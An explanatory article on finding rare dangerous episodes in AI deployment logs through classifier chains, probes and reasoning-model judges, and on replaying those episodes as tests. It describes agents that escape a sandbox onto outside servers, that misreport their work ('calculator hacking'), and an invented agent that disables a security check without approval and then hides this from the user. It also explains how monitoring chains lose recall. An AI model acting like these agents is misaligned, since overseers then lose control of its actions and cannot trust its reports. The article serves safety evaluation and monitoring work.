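# Finding rare high-stakes episodes in AI deployment logs with classifiers, and the selection bias that results

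## Why dangerous episodes have to be searched for

Companies that run AI models keep deployment logs, which record how people use the models. A log is a collection of episodes, each of which is one conversation with a chatbot or one run of an agent (a model that carries out a task by calling software tools). Most episodes involve ordinary tasks, such as debugging a script or rewriting a cover letter. High-stakes episodes are the very small number in which the model did serious harm or was in a position to do so. A developer that finds these episodes can use them to test its next model by putting it in the same situations.

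The usual tool for finding dangerous episodes is a filter, a classifier or chain of classifiers that scores logged episodes and flags those above a threshold for review. The flagged episodes that reviewers confirm become a mined test set. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" evaluations are similar. They consist of real user prompts that earlier led a model to misbehave, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). A dangerous episode that the filter scores below the threshold never reaches such a test set, so the results depend on the filter as well as on the model under test.

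### What a log holds

A chat log holds the user's messages and the model's replies, and the developer may also have the model's written reasoning. An agent's log holds a sequence of steps. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) describes each step by the tool's name, the arguments the agent gave it and the output it returned. One agent run can contain hundreds of these tool calls.

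Evaluators can rarely use everything a company stores. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement. They excluded Temporary Chats, employee traffic, enterprise accounts, traffic from outside software that calls the models directly, and the coding agent Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical reasons. A separate experiment used about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI's own staff. The main study could not include dangerous episodes from any of the excluded channels.

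The text of an episode also leaves out most of its consequences. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions. They mainly rated each conversation's potential for harm, and they treat their counts of actual harm as a likely lower bound, because a user who acts on bad advice and regrets it may never return to say so.

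### Why evaluators want real episodes

The alternative is to write the tests by hand or have a model generate them. Williams and colleagues see three weaknesses in this approach. First, whoever writes a test suite thinks of only some of the situations in which a new model might misbehave. Second, prompts chosen for their difficulty are not representative of what users send, so the failure rate on them is a poor estimate of the rate in use. Third, models can often tell that they are being tested (evaluation awareness) and may act differently.

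The same paper also measures how recognisable tests are. GPT-5.2 worked through several traditional evaluations, and a separate call to GPT-5.2 then read each full record and judged whether it came from real use or from a test. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of these evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. This measures what a model can work out when asked. Unprompted remarks were much rarer. In its own reasoning, the model stated that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment evaluations and in 0.018% of production traffic.

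The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI reports that models which reason a lot about their oversight heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, the opposite of what one would expect. Real episodes lack many of the artificial cues, but building a test from one still requires someone to reconstruct the situation convincingly for a new model.

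### Sampling, filtering and the words for their errors

The simplest way to choose episodes from a log for examination is a uniform sample, which gives every eligible episode the same inclusion probability, or chance of being chosen. If a log has 1,000 episodes and 10 are dangerous, the base rate, meaning the share of all episodes that are of the kind sought, is 1%. A uniform sample of 100 gives each episode an inclusion probability of 10% and contains one dangerous episode on average.

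Suppose a filter flags 20 episodes from the same log, and 8 of them are dangerous. Its precision, the share of flagged episodes that are dangerous, is 8/20, or 40%. Its recall, the share of all dangerous episodes that it flags, is 8/10, or 80%. The filter finds eight times as many dangerous episodes as the sample did, with far less reading. But if all 8 contain an explicit threat and the 2 it missed do not, anyone who studies only the flagged cases will conclude that all dangerous episodes contain a threat, when only 80% do. This 20-point error is selection bias, which arises when the episodes examined differ systematically from those left out.

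Precision depends heavily on the base rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes the point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Abbasi and colleagues give the general formula, in which π is the base rate, TPR the share of true cases flagged (the recall) and FPR the share of harmless cases flagged:

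precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If a disease affects 100 people in a million, a test that catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy will find 99 patients and raise 9,999 false alarms, so its precision is about 1%.

Detectors for AI agents are less accurate than that. One that Abbasi and colleagues trained to spot hijacked agents would score a random attacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time. With 2% of sessions under attack, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the same formula, at a base rate of one in 10,000 it would raise roughly 2,500 false alerts for every true one. Having a grader (a model or person that labels episodes) go through the whole log once therefore doesn't solve the problem. At these base rates, most of the episodes that even a good grader flags are false alarms, and someone has to separate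 them from the real cases.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Let p be the base rate and N the size of a uniform sample. The expected number of cases is N × p. The chance that the sample contains no case at all is

(1 − p)^N

since each of the N episodes must turn out to be something else. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, set against a simulation of 1 million. The expected number of cases is 0.1, and the formula gives about 0.905. Roughly nine such samples in ten would show nothing. For a 95% chance of catching even one case, the sample would have to contain about 30 million conversations.

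A sample of N episodes with no dangerous ones still sets an upper limit on their rate, p. At 95% confidence, that limit solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so the limit is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 3,000 episodes shows that the rate is probably below one in 1,000. A clean sample of 1 million shows that it is probably below three in a million, which still allows up to 300 cases a day at 100 million conversations a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can respond safely throughout a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information once it is processing billions of requests.

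The relative standard error of an estimated rate is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of episodes labelled and p is the true rate, so an error of 10% requires around 100 cases. Finding that many means labelling a million episodes at a base rate of one in 10,000, and a billion at one in 10 million. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) states the general rule that, for a fixed relative precision, the number of labelled samples grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to OpenAI's simulated deployments, which lose resolution as events become rarer.

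Some failures this infrequent still matter because a single occurrence does serious damage. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) lists an agent run that deletes a production database and one that makes an irreversible financial transaction. A developer might tolerate milder failures at the same rate.

### How rare the real cases are

Published base rates come from developers' own traffic. The first three rows of the table count GPT-5.4 replies that broke OpenAI's content rules, according to a grader model that checked the last reply in each sampled conversation. The fourth row counts conversations in which Claude did things like confirm a user's delusion or supply made-up information. The last two rows count messages that suggest a mental health crisis or suicidal thoughts, whether or not the model responded well. The last column is calculated by multiplication.

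| What the developer counted | Source | Rate per 100,000 | Expected in a uniform sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed sexual content | Williams and colleagues | 110.2 replies | 11 |
| Hate | Williams and colleagues | 39.0 replies | 4 |
| Extremism | Williams and colleagues | 4.6 replies | 0.5 |
| Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality | Sharma and colleagues | 76 conversations | 8 |
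| Signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | OpenAI | 50 messages | 5 |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | OpenAI | 10 messages | 1 |

A uniform sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 770 cases of sexual content, which is enough to work with. The same sample would contain only about 32 cases of extremism, and smaller samples soon contain too few to be useful. The extremism rate for the earlier GPT-5.2 was 0.8 per 100,000, which is one or two cases in a sample of about 200,000 conversations. The apparent fivefold rise between the two models is therefore measured from a baseline of very few cases.

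A low rate can still mean a large number of episodes. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Even so, a sample small enough for people to read would contain almost no dangerous episodes. These categories are common enough to have a published rate, but OpenAI says that some consequential failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic at all.

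### A worked detection threshold

Williams and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to preregister a public prediction, meaning they fixed it in writing before seeing the relevant data. They predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic above a certain detectable rate. To calculate that rate, they required a new kind of failure to appear at least 10 times in the sample. They allowed for up to 10 new kinds and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. With about 700,000 conversations, the lowest rate that meets these conditions is 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000. At that rate, the sample would contain 20 cases on average, and fewer than 10 in only about one of every 200 such samples. The rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004% for the same sample, nearly seven times lower, but it covers only one kind of failure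 and assumes that a single case is enough for someone to notice.

Their audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. That supports the prediction only if the audit works, and the calculation assumes perfect recall for anything that appears 10 times or more. The paper itself describes the evidence for this assumption as limited. Run on earlier data, the audit would have caught "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, but that is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. Where developers have measured recall, it has been imperfect. The screening classifier that Sharma and colleagues used as a first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. A failure that looks like normal work could appear 50 times among 700,000 conversations without anyone noticing, and the binomial formula would not reveal the miss.

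### An invented log

No developer knows how many dangerous episodes its log contains, so the numbers in this example are invented. A log of 10 million episodes contains 1,000 dangerous ones, a base rate of 0.01%. Of these, 800 are overt failures, which are plain from the text of the episode, as when the model writes out instructions for a weapon. The other 200 are inconspicuous failures, which look like ordinary work. For example, an agent might weaken a security check in the middle of a long and otherwise competent code change.

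At one minute per episode, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years to read the whole log. A uniform sample of 10,000 episodes is manageable, but it contains only one dangerous episode on average and none at all 37% of the time. It has an 82% chance of containing no inconspicuous failures. To find 100 dangerous episodes by uniform sampling, a developer would have to examine about a million episodes and could expect about 80 overt failures and 20 inconspicuous ones, the same four-to-one mix as in the log. A filter could find 100 cases with a small fraction of that work, but it would not necessarily preserve that mix.

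The 200 inconspicuous failures make up 0.002% of the log. Even if they were all of one kind, they would be below the 0.00286% that OpenAI's researchers set as their limit of detection. A uniform sample of 700,000 would contain 14 of them on average, but about one such sample in nine would contain fewer than the required 10. Even when a sample contained enough of them, the reviewers would still have to recognise them.

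## How filters pick episodes out of the traffic

A filter for a large log is usually a chain of classifiers, because a classifier that uses little enough compute to run on every episode is rarely accurate enough to trust. That kind of classifier scores every episode first. A reasoning model, which is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, then reads the episodes that scored high, and people review those that remain.

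OpenAI monitors its most capable models with a system of this kind. It published a description on 29 October 2026, which NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) summarise. Each stage in the table uses more computing power per episode than the one above it.

| Stage | What it examines | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Pass on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest |
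| Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Passes on signs of deception, unauthorised action or cheating on evaluations |
| Investigating agent | The agent's whole history, with the option of running code to check evidence | Reconstructs what happened |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The record of the run alongside network logs and other system data | Decides whether to alert a person |

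This system is mainly meant to stop incidents as they happen, but one of its investigating agents looks for behaviour worth studying, as a developer searching old logs would.

### Eligible logs

A filter can search only the traffic connected to it. In July 2026, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those tests, Diario TI reports. When the company later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors on, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Classifier accuracy therefore played no part in the original failure to notice the escape.

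Filters also remove episodes that don't fit the purpose of a search. Sharma and colleagues discarded purely technical exchanges at the start of their study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They also discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because they think a model should not empower such users. This filter makes sense for studying how chatbots might harm their users, but a developer that used it to look for help with weapons would find almost nothing.

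### A cheap score for every episode

The simplest cheap classifier is logistic regression on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a language model computes from a text in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer labels some episodes as dangerous or harmless and fits one weight to each position in the list. An episode with embedding x then gets the score

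score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, and b is a constant. If w·x + b comes to 0, the score is 0.5. If it comes to −4, the score is about 0.02, and at +4 it is about 0.98. Fitting means choosing the weights that bring the labelled dangerous episodes as close as possible to 1 and the harmless ones as close as possible to 0.

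Once the embeddings exist, scoring 10 million episodes takes about ten billion multiplications, which a modern computer can do in seconds. The developer can store the embeddings and reuse them to search the same log for new kinds of failure.

Labels are harder to get, because a random batch of episodes contains too few dangerous examples for a classifier to learn from. OpenAI's LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. The name suggests a loop. In a typical loop of this kind, a reasoning model labels a small batch of episodes, and a logistic regression learns from those labels and scores the whole log. The reasoning model then labels a new batch of high-scoring episodes, and the cycle repeats.

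If the first round raises the share of dangerous episodes among the high scorers from one in 10,000 to one in 200, the next 10,000 episodes labeled from that group will include about 50 dangerous ones instead of about one. But each round looks for episodes similar to those found in earlier rounds, so the process can keep getting better at detecting one kind of failure and never find another.

### Probes on a model's activations

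A probe is a small classifier that applies similar arithmetic to a language model's internal state. As the model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. The probe learns which combinations of these numbers correlate with the property being sought.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare two ways of detecting high-stakes text from a model's activations. One subtracts the average activations of harmless examples from those of dangerous examples and measures how far a new text's activations lie in that direction. The other, logistic regression, detected high-stakes text better in the small model they studied.

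Either method scores each token, and the developer has to combine these scores into one for the episode. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 score +5 and the rest −1. A plain average gives −0.88, which the formula above turns into 0.29, so the episode looks harmless. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. If it gives half of the total weight to the 20 high-scoring tokens, the weighted average is +2 and the episode's score rises to 0.88.

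### How well the probes work

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They call an interaction high-stakes if the context indicates that the model's words or actions could have substantial real-world consequences, such as when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice.

Their training data was entirely synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote user messages for each in different tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and its confidence in that rating. The researchers dropped messages with medium stakes or low confidence. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by giveaway words such as "minor" and "trivial".

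The researchers also tested the probes on 6,461 cases from six other datasets, which included conversations between people and an AI assistant, medical records, doctor-patient dialogues, and prompts people had written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these cases too, and the researchers again removed the ambiguous ones and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. They checked some of the labels by hand and mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

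The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores, as Bajwa and Poesio point out, so it does not show how many false alarms a developer would face at a given threshold. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones. The best language model McKenzie and colleagues compared it with caught 55%.

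If those rates held for the invented log of 10 million episodes, the probe would flag 430 of the 1,000 dangerous episodes and about 100,000 harmless ones, a precision of 0.43%. Precision could well be lower in a real log, because it would contain the ambiguous cases that the researchers removed. Some false alarms have trivial causes. For example, the probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

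Probes make up for this by needing very little computation. According to the formulas in the paper, the best probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running Llama-3.1-8B as a separate monitor takes about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many, and Llama-3.3-70B takes about 140 billion. If the probe passes 1% of the traffic to Llama-3.3-70B, nearly all the monitoring computation is spent on that 1%, and the total is about a hundredth of what the large model would need to read everything.

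The calculation assumes that getting the activations requires no extra compute, which is true when the monitored model is already producing them to answer a user. If an old log contains only text, the developer would have to run the model over every episode again to use a new probe. The developer could store activations in advance, but for one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, at two bytes per number, 10 million conversations of 1,000 tokens each would take up about 160 terabytes. Embeddings are far smaller, so they are more practical for repeated searches of old logs.

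### What the cheap stage should pass on

McKenzie and colleagues also combined their probe with a language model, but they sent the model the cases nearest the middle of the ranking, where the probe was least certain, rather than the highest-scoring ones. They then averaged the probe's and the model's scores. One version used a specially trained Llama-3.1-8B on only 40% of cases and matched the accuracy of using it on all of them.

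Half the episodes in the test sets were high-stakes, so the boundary between high-stakes and other episodes fell around the middle of the ranking. In a log where one episode in 10,000 is dangerous, an episode in the middle of the ranking is almost certainly harmless, so a filter for rare events has to select episodes from the top instead.

The first filter should also pass on many episodes. The researchers suggest that a probe used as an initial filter could tolerate a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, at which it catches many more true cases. Researchers at Anthropic likewise found that probes work well as the first of two stages in detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The drawback is that a filter with a 20% false-positive rate would send about 2 million harmless episodes from a log of 10 million to the next stage.

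The first few dangerous episodes that a developer confirms can also help a filter find more. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would run raised its accuracy significantly.

### Reasoning models as the second reader

A reasoning model can compare a whole episode with a written policy and explain its decision. For instance, it can detect that an assistant promised to finish a task overnight and later admitted that it couldn't work in the background, even if no single message looks alarming.

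Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* describes a reasoning model that classifies text according to a policy the developer supplies. This takes time and computing power, and OpenAI warns that such a model is hard to use at large scale or in real time. OpenAI also says that a conventional classifier with enough good training data can still be more accurate on complex risks.

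Sharma and colleagues screened conversations with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then had the larger Claude Opus 4.5 read those that remained. Opus rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales, including how far the assistant might distort the user's view of reality. On a validation set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every case except the severe ones, which matter most in a search for dangerous episodes.

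### Searching for unhappy users

A filter can look for signs of a failure rather than the failure itself. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used reasoning models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. The models then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and quoted their evidence. Other steps grouped the diagnoses into common themes. Because the method doesn't need a predefined list of failures, it can find kinds that nobody had thought to test for.

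One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user came back to report that all the data was gone. The code alone would not have shown that anything was wrong. In another conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, which may have been part of a romance scam. The search found it only because the messages mentioned the user's distress, and Sheahan calls it a fortunate catch.

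Conversations in which the user's mood fell were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. That makes mood a useful clue but a weak filter. If one conversation in ten showed a fall in mood, and violations were twice as common in those conversations as in the rest, a search limited to them would find at most about 18% of all violations (0.2 / 1.1). Users may even like some of the harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

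Sheahan also compared the judging models, which scored each problem from 0 (no misalignment) to 7 (most severe) on a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Human experts supplied the reference labels. Newer models did better, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. The stronger models' severity scores were closer to the experts', and they had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Most of the improvement came from recall. Letting a model think for longer also improved its severity scores, though less than using a stronger model did.

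The test deliberately used a higher rate of problems than real traffic has, so a judge's precision would be lower on a real log. The ranking of the models is still useful because it means a developer can rerun an old search with a newer model and expect to find episodes that the previous one missed.

### Human review

Human reviewers come last because their time is the scarcest resource. At one minute each, 10,000 episodes take about 167 hours to review, or a month of full-time work. Long agent runs take much more than a minute to review, and at ten minutes each, 10,000 of them would take most of a year.

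Companies therefore send very little of the traffic to human reviewers. An OpenAI monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations, at most one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human review. Many of those came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. Outside such tests, no conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. The monitor did flag every incident that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring about failures an employee would notice but is little evidence about other failures.

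Privacy concerns can prevent researchers from reading any of the conversations. Sharma and colleagues did not look at conversations without the users' permission, so they had Claude describe the relevant behaviour in each conversation, grouped similar descriptions and read summaries of the groups. In a search like that, no person checks the reasoning model's classification of an individual conversation.

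### Recall multiplies along the chain

An episode reaches the end of the chain only if every stage passes it on. Suppose the cheap classifier passes on 90% of dangerous episodes, the reasoning model passes on 80% of the ones it receives, and human reviewers recognise 90% of the ones they see. The recall of the whole chain is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648

or about 65%. Three fairly good stages together lose more than a third of the dangerous episodes. Flawless reviewers would raise the figure only to 72%, because they can't recognise an episode that never reaches them.

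Multiplying the stages' recalls gives the chain's exact recall when the developer measures each stage on the episodes that reach it. Developers often test every stage on the same set of examples instead, and then the chain's recall depends on how much the stages' misses overlap. It could be as high as 80%, the recall of the weakest stage, if the stages tend to miss the same episodes, but it falls to 60% if each stage misses different ones.

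The random 5% in OpenAI's system sends some episodes that the probes discard to the reviewer model anyway. This barely changes recall, since a first stage that catches 90% would go up to 90.5%. OpenAI includes the random sample because it is still studying whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment, Diario TI reports, and the sample shows what the probes don't flag. OpenAI's internal coding traffic and the training runs of its most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model.

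### Conduct, outcomes and opportunities

Filters also differ in what they look for. Some look for bad conduct by the model, such as lying about its progress. Others look for bad outcomes, such as lost data or a user in distress. A filter can also look for opportunities, situations where the model could have done serious harm, whether or not it did.

Bad conduct, bad outcomes and opportunities for harm often don't occur together. A model might recommend a dangerous dose of a drug to someone who ignores the advice, which is bad conduct without a bad outcome. A model might also follow a clear instruction correctly and still destroy files that the user turns out to need. An agent that finds an administrator's password and doesn't use it had an opportunity to cause harm but behaved well.

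The probes that McKenzie and colleagues built flag high-stakes situations, so a question about chest pain counts however well the model answers it. OpenAI's reviewer model selects episodes by how the AI behaved. Sheahan starts from an outcome, the user's worsening mood, and works back to the AI behavior that may have caused it.

Sharma and colleagues measured both opportunities and outcomes. They found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that such distortion had actually happened in 0.048%. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. The researchers found no cases of actual distortion in users' value judgments. Logs leave out most consequences, so outcome filters miss many outcomes unless the developer can compare the text with other records, as OpenAI's automated investigations do with network logs.

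A search for bad conduct returns only episodes in which the old model failed. A search for opportunities for it also returns episodes in which the model behaved well, so the developer can later work out how often the model failed when it had the chance. Opportunities are much more common, however, and this search also returns many ordinary medical and legal questions.

### Setting the threshold

Every filter needs a cut-off score, and the right one depends on how many episodes the next stage can handle. A developer with time to review 10,000 episodes out of 10 million can rank them all by score and take the top 0.1%, a share called the flag rate.

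The UK AI Security Institute also chose a flag rate of 0.1% when it tested a classifier for misaligned behaviour by AI agents. A model scored each record from 1 to 100, and the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 3 of about 3,000 ordinary records. With so few flagged records, the true flag rate could easily be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.3% by chance, or 2,000 to 30,000 flagged episodes in a log of 10 million. A developer can correct the threshold once the filter is running on real traffic.

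A fixed flag rate also limits how good the results can be. The quantities are related by

precision = recall × base rate / flag rate

If 0.01% of episodes are dangerous and a filter flags 0.1% of all episodes, its precision is at most 10% even if it catches every dangerous one, because it flags ten times as many episodes as are dangerous. When the target is more common, the flag rate limits recall instead. If 1% of episodes are opportunities for harm, a filter that flags 0.1% can catch at most a tenth of them.

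The alternative is to fix the cutoff score and let the number of flagged episodes vary. A new kind of failure that scores high will then produce more flags, an increase that a fixed flag rate would hide. But a sudden increase may overwhelm the reviewers.

### What the filter finds in the invented log

Suppose the developer of the invented log flags 0.1% of its 10 million episodes, with these results:

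| Kind of episode | In the log | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt failure | 800 | 600 | 75% |
| Inconspicuous failure | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Harmless | 9,999,000 | 9,390 | 0.09% |
| All | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

The filter's precision is 610/10,000, or 6.1%, and its recall is 610/1,000, or 61%. This is good for rare-event detection, because a uniform sample of 10,000 episodes would contain about one dangerous episode.

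The overall recall of 61% is an average of 75% for overt failures and 5% for inconspicuous ones, so the filter is 15 times as likely to catch an overt failure. The log contains four overt failures for every inconspicuous one, but the flagged pile contains 60. Someone reading the pile would find an overt failure about once every 17 episodes and an inconspicuous one about once every 1,000.

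## How a flagged episode becomes a test

Reviewers of the 10,000 flagged episodes in the invented log could confirm up to 610 as dangerous. Each one records what an older model did. To find out what a new model would do in the same situation, the developer replays the episode, which means cutting the record at some point, giving the new model everything before the cut (the prefix) and letting it continue from there.

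Developers can also write new tests based on real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a new model for long-running tasks after several incidents, and had developed adversarial evaluations from the failures it observed. Improvements on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. The company adds that a useful evaluation should match the mix and length of real runs. Replaying the record of an incident keeps more of the original situation than writing a new scenario does.

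### From record to test case

The developer first removes anything that identifies the user. Williams and colleagues used software to strip account identifiers and personal information from ChatGPT conversations before using them. An agent's record requires more care because such details often have a function. If a file path contains an employee's name, and the software replaces the name in the user's request but not in the tool's output, the new model will look for a file that doesn't exist. It may then fail for a reason unrelated to its judgment, or treat the record as possibly tampered with.

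The next step is to choose where to cut the conversation. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages at random and deleted everything after each chosen message. Across hundreds of thousands of conversations, the cuts therefore reflect the points at which real users send messages. A developer with a single dangerous episode has to choose the point deliberately.

The new model then continues from the prefix under conditions that resemble production as closely as possible. In the ChatGPT experiments, it wrote only one reply. Simulating several more turns in preliminary trials did not meaningfully improve the estimates. But those estimates were for fairly common kinds of misbehaviour, and a single reply may reveal little about harm that builds up over a long exchange.

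Finally, a grader labels the new model's output. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and had it label only the last reply. This restriction is essential for dangerous episodes because the prefix may already contain misconduct by the older model, which a grader labelling the whole conversation would attribute to the new one.

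### Where to cut

Consider an invented agent episode:

1. A user asks the agent to get a failing software release out by the end of the day.
2. The agent reads the error log and finds that a security check is rejecting one of the packages.
3. It opens the settings file, where a comment says that nobody may turn off the check without the security team's approval.
4. It writes in its reasoning that waiting for approval would take too long.
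5. It turns off the check, and the release goes out.
6. It tells the user that it fixed a configuration problem.

The first warning sign is in step 4. If the developer cuts the episode before that step, the new model has to make the decision itself, whereas a later cut gives it a record in which it has apparently already decided to break the rule. The table uses invented failure rates to show how much this could matter.

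| Cut after | What the new model has to do | What counts as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | Find its own way to repair the release | Turning off the check without approval | 4% |
| Step 3 | Decide whether to obey the comment | Turning off the check without approval | 10% |
| Step 4 | Abandon a plan that appears to be its own | Turning off the check without approval | 30% |
| Step 5 | Report what has happened | Hiding the change from the user | 60% |

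The rate after step 2 is low because the new model often solves the problem another way. Suppose it reaches the settings file in 40% of replays and turns off the check in 10% of those. The failure rate is then

0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

or 4%. A cut after step 3 skips the 40% and measures only the 10%. It produces more failures to study for the same number of replays, but it overstates how often the new model would break this rule if a user gave it the job from the start. The early cut also leaves room for failures that the older model never committed, such as replacing the rejected package with an unsafe one.

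A cut after step 5 tests honesty about a breach that has already happened. This is useful because agents do take over work that other agents have left in a bad state, but the 60% can't be compared with the other rates. The prefix may well leave out the older model's reasoning, depending on what the developer stores. If it does, the cut after step 4 gives the new model exactly the same information as the cut after step 3.

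Published work on real misbehaving agents gives little guidance on where to cut a record. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) needed authentic records of real use for *EvalDetectBench*, a benchmark of how well models tell tests from real use. They took most of their agent runs from DataClaw, a tool people use to publish their own histories with coding agents. In one selected group of runs, agents took unauthorised actions, went beyond the task or deleted data, and the researchers cut these runs "around the misbehaviour signal". The exact position of the cut matters less in their benchmark, because the judge only has to say whether a record looks like a test. In a test of behaviour, a prefix that includes a deletion would measure something different from one that stops just before it.

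### Turns from an older model

Unless the cut comes right after the user's first message, the prefix contains replies or actions by the older model, so the new model has to continue from choices it might not have made.

Williams and colleagues measured how much this distorts the results. They write 5.4 → 5.2 for GPT-5.4 continuing conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun, and 5.4 → 5.4 for GPT-5.4 continuing its own. The forecast for GPT-5.4 came from the former. Writing r for the rate of some misbehaviour, its ratio to the real rate splits into two factors:

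r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(production) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(production)]

The factor in the left-hand brackets is the effect of the older model's prefixes, and the other is the effect of replay conditions that differ from production. If the older prefixes halve the rate and the replay conditions double it, the two effects cancel out and the forecast is correct by luck.

The replay conditions caused most of the largest errors. The worst error was for calculator hacking, where the replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the production system, and say they have since fixed the problem. With perfect replay conditions, the prefixes alone would have caused an error of about 2.5-fold at most.

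That is encouraging, but it applies to ordinary conversations and to two closely related models. Prefixes from dangerous episodes are a harder case because reviewers selected them for the older model's behavior, which had begun to go wrong or was about to. A better-behaved successor might rarely get into the same position. In the invented episode, it would get there 40% of the time.

Moving the cut back a few messages doesn't remove the older model's influence. Li and colleagues had six models judge records of real agent use produced by the same six models. Which model produced a record explained 11.25% of the variation in how much it looked like a test, and every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's records the most natural. The judges then regenerated up to nine messages at the end of each record. The original model still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation, with no steady decline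 as more messages were replaced. These results cover only how a record looks to a judge and don't show that the new model would act differently because of it. They do mean that some replays will look more like tests than others for reasons unrelated to the task.

### Replaying an agent's tools

An agent needs responses from its tools, and the new model may call a tool the older one never used. Developers often can't rebuild every file, server and account as it was at the time. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would be dangerous, because the model could do the damage the developer is trying to predict.

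Williams and colleagues use another language model to simulate what each tool would have returned, an approach that earlier researchers developed. They gave this simulator four aids:

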